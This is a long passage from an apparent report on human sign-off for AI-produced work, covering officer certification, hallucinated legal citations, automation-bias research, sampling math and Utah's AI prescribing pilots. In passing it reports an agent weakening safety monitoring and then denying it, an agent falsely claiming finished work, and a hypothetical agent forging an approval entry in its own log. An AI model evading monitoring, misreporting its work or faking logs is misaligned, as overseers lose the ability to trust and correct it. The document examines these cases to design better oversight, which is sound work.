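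The example is a good warning about automated controls, but it doesn't show much about AI models, since a simple threshold rule could fail in the same way. The argument also leaves out how badly a chain of people can work. If the SEC is right, Kraft Heinz's purchasing staff could have explained every contract, but they disguised the terms because their bonuses depended on it, an incentive a model doesn't have. Larkfield could also run the model on two years of past warranty estimates, compare the results with customers' later claims, and learn how often it is wrong, which few officers know about their own staff.

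So the officer may have a weaker or stronger basis for signing than before, depending on whether anyone tests the model and whether the reviewer has something to compare its output with. Sampath recommends both and says the finance department should set the thresholds. Companies often leave this to their IT department, which may not know what a reasonable warranty allowance is.

The officer may not even know that a model was involved, since hardly any companies in EY's survey asked their sub-certifiers about AI.

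Regulators have offered certifying officers little specific help. Sampath reports that the PCAOB has said in public remarks that AI should support professional judgment, not replace it, and that there should be clear records of how people generate and review its output. But the PCAOB regulates auditors. Company officers answer to the SEC, which lets each company set its own process for certifying. The judges in *SEC v. Jensen* held that officers need a sufficient basis for signing but did not say how much evidence is enough.

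### Editors and medicine makers

The European Union's AI Act gives publishers a reason to take responsibility for AI-generated text. Under Article 50, an organization that uses AI to generate text informing the public on a matter of public interest must disclose that it did so. The duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

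An editor who relies on this exemption doesn't certify anything, unlike a lawyer, who signs each court filing. The Act lets the publisher hold the responsibility as a company, so it doesn't require any individual to be identified. It also doesn't define how thorough the review must be. A publisher that breaks the labeling rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but an outsider would have trouble detecting the violation.

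A publisher that thinks readers distrust AI-generated text has an incentive to call it reviewed and leave off the AI label, and a quick skim takes much less work than checking every claim. Readers see the same unlabeled article whether it was skimmed or checked, and they lose a label that might have made them more careful. In the exemption's favor, an editor can refuse to publish, and a publisher that is responsible for an article may be held liable for it under libel law.

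The European Commission took a stricter approach to medicines in a 2025 draft of Annex 22, part of its manufacturing rules. A named "qualified person" must already certify each batch of a medicine before the maker can sell it in the EU. The draft would bar generative AI from uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or the reliability of data. It would allow other models for those uses only if the models stop learning once in use and always give the same output for the same input.

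For less critical uses, the draft would allow generative AI if qualified, trained staff make sure that its output is suitable. Unlike the AI Act's exemption, the draft also covers manufacturers that test a model less because a person will make the final decision. Such a manufacturer would have to keep records of the human reviews, and might have to review every output. The less a manufacturer knows about its model, the more checking it would have to do and document.

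### Certifying an AI model

In 2024 California came close to requiring corporate officers to sign for the AI models themselves. The July draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Each year, the developer's chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that the company had complied with the bill's safety requirements.

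Those requirements included a written safety plan, safeguards and the ability to shut the model down. They also barred the company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm. The officer could not honestly sign if she thought the risk was unreasonable, but she was not promising that the model was safe.

Opponents especially attacked the perjury clause. The startup investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate how people would misuse their software. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) calls this a misreading, because perjury in California requires a person to willfully state something she knows is false. An honest mistake about a model would not have counted. A more reasonable worry was that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause.

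In August the sponsor of SB 1047 removed the perjury penalty. Calvin, who worked for a group that supported the bill, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the certification became a "statement of compliance" sent to the state's attorney general and covered by existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency. Brookings thought the change might not matter much, because prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even less often. The record of Section 906, which also requires proof of what the signer knew, supports that view.

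Another amendment, which probably mattered more, allowed the attorney general to seek civil penalties only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A company whose officer signed without checking would have faced no penalty under the bill unless the violation led to such harm or threat.

The bill that the California Legislature passed at the end of August kept the most promising part of the certificate, a description of how the signing officer had verified compliance. The officer had to list the materials she had reviewed and the tests behind her statement, and give contact details for any outside experts she had relied on. Section 302 has no similar requirement. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have compared the officer's list with the company's records or called the experts. Lawyers might soon have produced a standard list for every officer to sign, but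 a false entry on that list would still have been easier to prove than a false claim about what the officer believed.

The timing was a worse problem, because a developer had up to 30 days after first releasing a model to submit the statement. If an officer had doubts and refused to sign, her company would have missed a legal deadline, but the model would already have been in public use. The ban on releasing a dangerous model applied from the start, but it did not depend on anyone's signature.

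Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. California's next attempt, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and does not require an officer's signature. It makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and prohibits misleading statements about it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, lawmakers exempted statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

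No major AI safety law in force in 2026 appears to require a named officer to certify that a model is safe. SB 53 places its duties on the company and doesn't require a named officer to certify anything. The EU AI Act also places its duties for general-purpose models on the companies that provide them. New York's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53, was not due to take effect until 2027.

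## How often people catch errors in AI work they approve

Lawyers in US federal courts certify every document they file, whether or not AI helped write it. Briefs cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, and AI systems sometimes invent, or "hallucinate", decisions with a plausible name, court and quotation. Anyone with a legal database can check within minutes whether a cited decision exists, so court filings are one of the few places where outsiders can count errors in work that a person certified.

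### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments have support, to the best of her belief "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". She therefore also certifies that she made a reasonable inquiry, whereas a corporate officer's statements about accuracy cover only what the officer knows.

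*Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a Northern District of Alabama order punishing three lawyers, recounts that the rule on signing court filings once depended on what the signer believed, and that its drafters changed it because that standard wasn't working. Judges now ask whether the signer's inquiry was reasonable, so a lawyer who cites an invented case without looking it up can't defend herself by saying she thought it was real. The duty is also personal, and under a 1989 Supreme Court decision she can't delegate it.

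### Briefs that nobody checked

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute, a lawyer used AI tools to produce an outline for a brief and sent it to colleagues at another firm, K&L Gates. He didn't tell them that AI had done the research, and they didn't ask. They put the material into the brief, and apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations. According to the order from the Central District of California (2025), about nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the decisions did not exist.

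The brief's reader, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle disputes over evidence, caught the problem. He found the brief persuasive enough to look up its authorities, and couldn't find two of them. When he emailed the lawyers, K&L Gates sent back a new version the same day with those two citations removed but about half a dozen other AI errors still in it. The judge wrote that he had come close to putting the invented material into a judicial order.

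A small check would probably have been enough. If nine of 27 citations are wrong and somebody looks up three at random, the chance that all three are sound is:

(18/27) × (17/26) × (16/25) ≈ 0.28

So three lookups would have had about a 72 percent chance of hitting a bad citation, and five lookups about 89 percent.

In *Johnson v. Dunn*, three lawyers each relied on another. William Cranford drafted two motions and sent them to his supervisors. One supervisor, Matthew Reeves, added citations from ChatGPT without verifying them. Cranford checked the additions for typing errors, then signed and filed the motions. He told the court that he did not usually check citations his supervisors had added. The head of the group, William Lunsford, scanned one motion and approved it within about fifteen minutes, partly because Reeves had already reviewed it. Five citations were false, and the opposing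 side found them.

The law firm then paid for an outside review, in which 28 lawyers rechecked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabrications. Lunsford said the supervisors mostly took citations from earlier briefs, so a junior lawyer who signed without looking was almost always safe, which is probably why the habit lasted. Even before one supervisor switched to ChatGPT, the junior lawyer's signature was not a check on the citations.

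Rule 11 did not apply, because it excludes motions about the exchange of evidence. The state's rule on candor forbids only knowing falsehoods, and two of the three lawyers did not know AI was involved. The judge relied instead on the court's inherent power, which requires bad faith or something equivalent, and found that all three had met that standard by making no effort to verify anything. She publicly reprimanded them, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She did not sanction the firm, since it had warned its lawyers about invented citations in 2023 and required them to get permission before using such tools for research. In *Lacey*, the two firms had to pay $31,100 for what the order called a "collective debacle", but the individual lawyers received no penalty.

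Adding signers does not seem to help much. In a February 2026 patent case, the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers who signed for the company Lexos had violated Rule 11. Two had never read the filings, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*. A third read them without checking the citations, though he had caught a citation error in an earlier brief in the same case.

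Some courts are more lenient with the last person to sign. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers in violation but fined only two. The third, a local lawyer, had said he received the filing at the last minute. The Eastern District of Pennsylvania fined the lawyer who drafted a brief but not her local colleague, although neither had checked the AI's work. This may be fair to the people involved, but it also means that a lawyer who receives a brief too late to check it may sign at little risk, even though the late arrival is a good reason to refuse.

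### Whether sanctions have slowed the cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It held 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most of the American cases come from people without a lawyer. In October, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 US entries involving lawyers: 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to then.

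Sanctions did not stop the number of cases from growing in the first three years. In June 2023, the court in the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca*, imposed a $5,000 penalty on two New York lawyers and their firm. The penalty drew worldwide publicity, but cases multiplied afterward. The judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* called reprimands and modest fines "insufficient deterrents". Among the US cases in Vaquill's count where courts made lawyers pay, the median amount is still only $3,000.

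The worst penalties are now much heavier. In June 2026, a federal appeals court suspended lawyers for six months, according to Vaquill. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that in October a New York judge who had already ended a case over false citations ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000.

The number of cases per quarter has also begun to fall. Robert counts 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to November 23. Part of this decline may disappear, because decisions can take months to reach the database. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of 712 at the end of December 2025. Adding the 2026 figures gives 2,102, which is 232 short of the November total, so Charlotin must have found roughly that many older decisions later.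 He will presumably find more from this autumn.

Even if the decline is real, sanctions may have contributed little to it. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves could separate the two causes, because both groups use the improved tools but only lawyers can lose a license. If sanctions were driving the decline, lawyers' cases should fall faster. The quarterly figures combine the two groups, so we can't use them to make this comparison.

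Lawyers may also cite fewer invented cases without checking more. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who attributed invented quotations to real decisions. When the court pointed this out, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions in place. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. An error like this takes longer to find than an invented case because the cited case appears in a database and someone has to read it.

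### What the count leaves out

The database cannot show how often lawyers catch errors, because a lawyer who finds an invented case before filing deletes it. Suppose 400 filings with false citations reach the courts in a quarter. The public record would be the same whether lawyers had removed false citations from another 3,600 drafts, catching 90 percent of the bad drafts, or from only 100, catching 20 percent.

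The database also omits fake citations that no court addressed, as Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases*. A case may settle before anyone looks up the decisions cited in it. Nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write, so the share that contain errors is also unknown.

Academic papers allow a more reliable count. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 hallucinated references appeared in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Authors are responsible for their reference lists much as lawyers are for their briefs, but this count also misses any errors the authors removed before submission. To measure how many errors people catch, researchers therefore have to plant the errors themselves.

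### Planted errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor the gauges in a simulated cockpit. The gauges were always right, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

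Expertise helps people catch AI errors, but less than one might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans and gave them suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
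|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost the same when the AI's suggestions were good. A hospital that tested its radiologists only with a reliable system would not learn which of them could catch its mistakes. Even the most experienced group misread more than half the scans that came with a bad suggestion.

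Training people about AI does not remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI critically. Each doctor received six written cases and optional advice from a chatbot. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors' diagnostic scores averaged 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others.

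Errors are far more common in these studies than in most good systems today, which could bias the results either way. People who often encounter errors may become suspicious and catch more of them. When errors are rare, a reviewer who has approved two hundred sound pieces of work has little reason to expect an error in the next one.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI outperformed people. To improve AI work, a reviewer seems to need some skill or information that the AI lacks.

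### Making reviewers explain themselves

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used the simulated cockpit again in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) to test whether people check more when they must answer for their work. They told some students beforehand that they would have to justify their performance, and varied which aspect the students had to justify. Students who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer events that the aid had not announced and followed fewer of its wrong instructions.

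This is some of the best evidence in favor of certification because it concerns effort, unlike most of the experiments on signing. But the students could check easily, since the gauges were always right and took only a glance to read. They also didn't have a thousand documents to get through by noon, as someone signing mortgage affidavits might. And they expected to discuss what they had done, which few signers can expect unless something goes wrong.

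In *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that people judged better when they expected to explain how they reached their judgments than when they expected to be assessed only on the results. Their tasks did not involve AI. If the finding also applies to checking AI work, requiring a lawyer to say which of the cited court decisions she opened would improve her checking more than threatening her with a fine if one proves false.

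Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found in *Automation Bias* that telling professional pilots they were accountable made no clear difference. However, pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Formal accountability may add little for professionals who have worked under it for years.

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person cockpit crews missed events and followed wrong instructions from an automated aid as often as people working alone. Both crew members saw the same aid, just as all five Lexos lawyers saw the same brief.

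### Code review

AI agents have greatly increased the amount of code that developers have to approve. *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), by the analytics company Faros AI, used records from more than 10,000 developers and found that teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more pull requests. Review time rose by 91 percent, and bugs per developer rose by 9 percent. Faros AI sells tools that measure these metrics, and teams that adopt AI early may differ from others in other ways. Still, the figures suggest that reviewers became the bottleneck.

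A reviewer who falls behind can let the queue grow or read less of each change. Reading less would fit Peralta and colleagues' finding that reviewers left few visible traces on agents' pull requests.

There is better evidence on what happens when review is thin, though it predates AI agents. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality*, McIntosh and colleagues (2014) studied three large open-source projects. They estimated that parts of the software with little review had up to two more defects after release than well-covered parts. Where changes went through review but reviewers hardly took part, the estimate was up to five more. The study can't prove that poor review caused the defects, because code that gets little review may also be neglected in other ways. Still, it suggests that participation matters more than formal coverage.

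Developers who know their code well do reject AI work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a 2025 experiment by the research group METR, studied 16 developers working on projects they had contributed to for years. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Their sign-off was diligent in that they could refuse and often did, but METR did not measure how many errors they missed. The tools are much better now, so the share of suggestions worth refusing has surely fallen.

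### Why polished work is hard to check

Reviewers rarely check everything. They look for signs of trouble and examine the work closely where they find them. When a junior lawyer writes a brief, a clumsy paragraph or a half-finished citation may show where she didn't understand the law. Her supervisor can go straight to it and can guess that a smooth, confident section took some work.

In AI-generated work, polish no longer indicates effort. One of the invented quotations in *Lacey* was a long passage with a real case name, a volume, a page and a year, and it strongly supported the lawyers' position. Readers reasonably treat such detail as a sign that someone looked up the case, because a person could only have fabricated it deliberately, but an AI system produces it whether or not the case exists.

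An agent's report that it has finished is also weak evidence that the work is correct. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a test in which one model submitted work in every trial, but an outside check found that it had solved the problem in only 44 percent of them. Jarmak adds that a reviewer can seem ineffective when the fault lies in an interface that hides the evidence she needs. A developer who sees a short list of changes and a row of passed tests may not be able to tell whether the tests covered the part that matters.

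A tool's reputation can mislead lawyers too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in research systems that are sold to lawyers and look up real documents before answering. Those systems have since changed, but Charlotin still recorded cases in the spring of 2026 in which lawyers had used products from LexisNexis and Westlaw's CoCounsel.

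### When checking costs less than accepting

People seem to check an AI's work when the benefit justifies the effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI's explanation made a hard maze quick to check, and when a correct answer earned them more money. Explanations that were hard to follow helped less.

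The same reasoning applies to a lawyer. Suppose that checking every citation in a brief takes half an hour and costs $150. If 2 percent of AI-drafted briefs contain an invented case, courts notice half of those, and the penalty is the median $3,000, the expected fine for not checking is:

0.02 × 0.5 × $3,000 = $30

Considering fines alone, checking costs a lawyer more than it saves. A tenfold increase in fines would change that, and so would software that looks up every citation for $5. Most lawyers have other reasons to check, including their clients, reputations and licenses. But better AI can weaken review by lowering the expected fine. If the error rate falls to 0.2 percent, the expected fine is $3, which is less than even the $5 check. If thousands of lawyers skipped the check for that reason, they would let through every remaining error.

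Quick checks work best when they draw on a source that the AI didn't write. Searching a court's database will expose an invented case, and running a program will expose some kinds of broken code, however convincing they look. Asking the same chatbot whether its citations are real doesn't give that protection. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions they had cited, but ChatGPT had made up the copies too.

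A quick check can't establish whether a real case supports the argument, or whether a program does what the customer wanted. That takes someone who knows the subject. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 workers at small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria in 2023. The workers rarely found drafting the hard part. Most of their effort went into making a draft fit to send to a client, which meant verifying claims, finding real sources when the AI's references failed, and correcting what it got wrong about local institutions and languages. They would not hand some work to AI at all.

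The interviewed workers had advantages that the Lexos lawyers lacked. Many used the tools themselves, so they knew which parts came from AI, and they were also responsible for what the client received. They could check the draft against their own knowledge of the place. The interviews are self-reported and don't measure how many errors got through, but the workers did reject drafts, and some stopped using the AI when fixing its output took more effort than it saved.

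## How to design a human certificate for work done by AI agents

A person who signs for an AI agent's work is in much the same position as an officer at the top of a certification chain, who also signs for work they didn't do. The difference is that the bottom of the chain is an agent instead of a lower manager.

### An agent in place of a sub-certifier

Larkfield's Ohio manager knows how the office books its sales and could lose the job for signing a false form. An agent has no job, savings or license to lose, so threatening to punish it won't make it more careful. Larkfield could have its agent state after every task that it checked all the figures, but somebody would have to verify that statement too, because it can be false. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so.

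Copies of one agent also tend to make the same mistakes. If an AI model misreads one type of contract, every copy of it will probably do the same. Larkfield's fifteen sub-certifiers, by contrast, have different habits and blind spots, at least when they aren't all under the same pressure.

But an agent's work is easier to reconstruct than a person's. Software can record every file the agent opened and every command it ran. Larkfield can also rerun the task with the same agent or a different one and compare the results. Kraft Heinz could not rerun Hofmann's talks with a supplier to see what they had really agreed.

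A log is much less useful if the agent writes it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent then emails a document to a press address. Its own log has an entry for a user clicking to approve, but the server that issues permissions has no record of an approval for that email. Anyone who read only the agent's log would think the firm had kept its word. Digital signatures on the log would not help, because they protect existing entries from tampering but can't reveal an email that the agent never logged. The firm needs a second record from a system outside the agent's control, such as the gateway that all outgoing mail passes through.

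### Specific checks or a general assurance

Zhao argues that auditors can check a claim about an agent only if the claim specifies the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these, so auditors couldn't check it whatever records they had.

The same reasoning favors certificates that list specific checks, which is also the usual advice for sub-certifications. Suppose Larkfield uses agents to record its sales, and a reviewer signs that she compared the 40 largest entries for March with the warehouse's shipping slips and found that all 40 pumps had left by March 31. Another person can repeat that comparison in an afternoon.

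The drawback is that a reviewer with a list may check only what is on it. While comparing dates, she might notice a customer name that looks invented but have no place on the form to report it. Whoever writes the list also has to guess what mistakes the agent will make, and the next model may make different ones. Making a claim more precise can also narrow it. When Zhao rewrites the firm's promise so that someone can audit it, the new version no longer covers emails without attachments.

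A general assurance at least covers errors that nobody foresaw. Larkfield could get some of that benefit by adding an open question to the specific checks, such as "Did anything else look wrong?"

### Evidence kept with the signature

A company could keep the signature along with the exact version the reviewer saw, the documents she opened and the result of each check. In Zhao's example, the permission for an email names the recipient and includes a fingerprint computed from the attachment. If the agent changes the attachment after a person approves it, it no longer matches the fingerprint.

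Storing all this costs money and may mean holding confidential data for years. A company's lawyers may also prefer thin records, since the other side in a lawsuit can demand to see them. Evidence can also be faked, as when BF Borgers had working papers for audits that nobody had done, and an AI model can write a convincing review note in seconds. Larkfield would do better to rely on its warehouse system's record that the reviewer opened a slip than on her note saying she did.

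Zhao acknowledges that even a full set of records can't show what an approver understood. Good records would show whether a reviewer opened the material, but probably not whether they read it.

### How many outputs one person can sign for

Suppose Larkfield's agents record 4,000 sales a week, and a reviewer needs ten minutes to check one entry against the order and the shipping slip:

4,000 × 10 minutes = 40,000 minutes ≈ 667 hours

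That is full-time work for about 17 people. If Larkfield gave the job to one person working 40 hours a week, she would have 36 seconds per entry, about as long as some mortgage employees had for each affidavit.

A weekly limit on entries per signer would prevent this. At ten minutes per entry, one reviewer could sign for no more than 240 a week. Larkfield would have to hire more reviewers, use fewer agents or admit that nobody reads most of the entries. An outsider could easily enforce the limit by counting signatures.

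But hiring 17 reviewers might cost more than the agents save. If only one entry in a thousand is wrong, the reviewers would spend 667 hours a week looking for four errors. A manager can also evade the limit by bundling ten entries and calling them one item. And a reviewer may stay within the limit and still not pay attention.

### Reading a sample

Larkfield could instead have a reviewer check a random sample. Suppose a share p of the entries is defective and she picks n of them. Each pick is sound with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n are sound is (1 − p)^n. The chance that her sample includes at least one defective entry is therefore:

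1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose 2 percent of the entries are defective and Larkfield wants a 95 percent chance of including at least one. It needs 0.98^n to be no more than 0.05:

n = log 0.05 ÷ log 0.98 ≈ 148.3

So she has to check 149 entries, which takes about 25 hours instead of 667. (The formula treats the picks as independent. Because she never picks the same entry twice, 146 would be enough.)

This assumes that she recognizes every defect she sees. The most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment got fewer than half the scans right when the suggestion was wrong. If Larkfield's reviewer recognizes half of the defects, each pick has only a 1 percent chance of exposing one:

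n = log 0.05 ÷ log 0.99 ≈ 298.1

She now needs 299 entries, or about 50 hours.

These numbers depend on what "half" means. If she has an even chance of noticing each defect, a larger sample makes up for her misses. If she always notices wrong dates but never notices invented customers, even a much larger sample won't help her find the invented customers.

If a perfect reviewer finds nothing wrong in 149 entries, Larkfield can be fairly confident that fewer than 2 percent are defective. But 2 percent of 4,000 entries is 80, so dozens could still be wrong. If 80 are wrong, the sample will contain about three of them on average, and correcting only those leaves about 77 in the accounts. Finding an error is useful mainly as a reason to look for its cause and recheck every entry it might have affected.

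A sample is also a poor way to find one large error. If a single entry wrongly records a $5 million sale, a sample of 149 has less than a 4 percent chance of including it. Larkfield should check all its largest entries and sample the rest.

A sample drawn from a whole quarter can miss errors concentrated in one week. Suppose the agents make 80 errors in the last week of December and none earlier in the quarter. A sample of 149 entries from that week will very probably include an error, but a sample of the same size from all 52,000 entries in the quarter has only about a 20 percent chance of including one. The reviewer should also draw the sample after the agents finish, so that the agents can't treat the sampled entries differently.

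A reviewer who has done all this can truthfully certify that she examined 149 randomly chosen entries and found no defects, but she has no basis for certifying that the other 3,851 are accurate.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing a gradual move from full review to reviewing samples. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax state rules for a company that wants to try an AI product, if the agency that regulates the field agrees. In October 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes acne creams and gels to adults with mild or moderate acne.

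The review stages below combine the state's account, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, with the patient numbers in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026):

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly |
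| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews at least 10 percent each month, plus every reported side effect or disagreement |

To advance, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval. If a severe event occurs later, the company must report it within 24 hours and go back to having physicians review every prescription.

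By the sampling formula, the rate of serious reactions that these conditions can rule out depends on the number of patients. If 3 percent of patients would have a serious reaction, there is still about a 5 percent chance of seeing none among the first 100. After 500 patients without one, Nolla could rule out rates above about 0.6 percent with 95 percent confidence. That may be good enough for an acne cream, but it would not be for a heart drug.

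The 10 percent rule is weakest when Nolla issues few prescriptions. If it issues 200 a month, a physician reads 20 of them. If 2 percent of prescriptions are inappropriate, the sample has a one in three chance of including at least one inappropriate prescription. At 2,000 prescriptions a month, the chance is 98 percent. Requiring physicians to review a minimum number of prescriptions would protect patients better than requiring a minimum percentage.

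Utah has already corrected a similar weakness in an older pilot. Since January 2026, Doctronic's AI has proposed renewals of about 190 common medications. Originally, the company could apply to end advance physician approval of each renewal after filling 250 prescriptions in total. Now it has to fill 250 in each group of medications. Under the old rule, a good record on blood pressure pills could have let the AI renew antidepressants with hardly any testing.

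In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, mainly on the ground that a physician was still reviewing every renewal (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

### Machine checking in place of reading

Sometimes a computer can check all of the work, so people have to read very little of it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He made the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, and it is 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line a second without sleeping would take more than six months. But Alpöge released it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step.

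The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, is itself a certificate. The people who maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, "hereby certify" that the statement and the proof are correct, and they list four checks:

- Experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors and obtained the same file.
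- Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, written separately and in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so Alpöge had not added an assumption. Sutherland used Claude to run the checks, but the verdicts came from ordinary checking programs that anyone can run.

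According to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), nobody had yet understood the proof. The certificate still passes the test for a diligent sign-off, because the signers would have refused if the proof had failed to compile or the theorem hadn't matched. So a diligent signer doesn't always have to read the work.

People do have to read the statement, because a computer can confirm that a proof is valid without confirming that it proves what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Here Mathlib already contained the statement, so Alpöge could not word it to suit the proof. The release also includes statements about related functions, which are in its own wording. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through these statements, about twenty lines altogether, and shows that two of them would be false if they said "at least" instead of "greater than".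 The checkers would never accept a proof of a false statement, but they would accept a proof of a true statement that was weaker than advertised, and only a reader who knows the subject would notice the difference.

Few kinds of work have a short statement of what counts as correct. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note that programs can verify much of what coding agents produce, but legal work needs a qualified practitioner's judgment.

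Larkfield's sales entries are somewhere in between. A program could compare all 4,000 with the warehouse's shipping slips overnight. The reviewer would then have to vouch for the slips and for the rule that a sale counts on the day the pump ships. If the Ohio staff print slips for pumps that are still in the warehouse, every entry will still pass. She could check for this by counting the pumps there in the 25 hours she would have spent on the sample.

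### Refusing without a penalty

None of these checks will make a reviewer diligent if the consequences of refusing to sign are too severe for them. Wells Fargo's managers stopped a trial run in which employees read affidavits before signing them, and companies that admitted weak controls before restating their accounts tended to fare worse than those that hadn't.

Utah tries to avoid this in its AI pilots. Companies must treat handing a case to a physician as the AI system working correctly, and the state says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by handing over fewer cases.

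The physicians reviewing Doctronic's work have been willing to disagree with it. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the AI proposed a renewal in 72 percent of cases, and physicians wanted more information, such as a lab result, before agreeing to 9 percent of those. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, so some of these disagreements may be ordinary differences of opinion.

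Reviewers who face no penalty for refusing may refuse too often. If a physician could lose her license for approving a bad renewal but faces no penalty for delaying a good one, she will delay whenever she has a slight doubt, and patients will wait for their pills. Similarly, the AI referred 28 percent of cases to physicians, who considered 31 percent of those referrals overly cautious. The state thinks excess caution is welcome in a new system and can be reduced later.

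Utah's rules also penalize disagreement. Nolla needs 95 percent agreement to advance, so each time a physician disagrees, the company moves closer to missing its target. Doctronic's 91 percent would have fallen short. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports an earlier figure of more than 96 percent for Nolla, which leaves little room for disagreement. A physician paid by the company might feel some pressure to agree with a borderline prescription, even if nobody mentions the target.

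A company can reduce this pressure by sending refusals to someone who isn't responsible for the deadline. At Larkfield that could be the internal auditor instead of the controller, whose department needs the entries finished by the end of the month.

### Re-checking signed work

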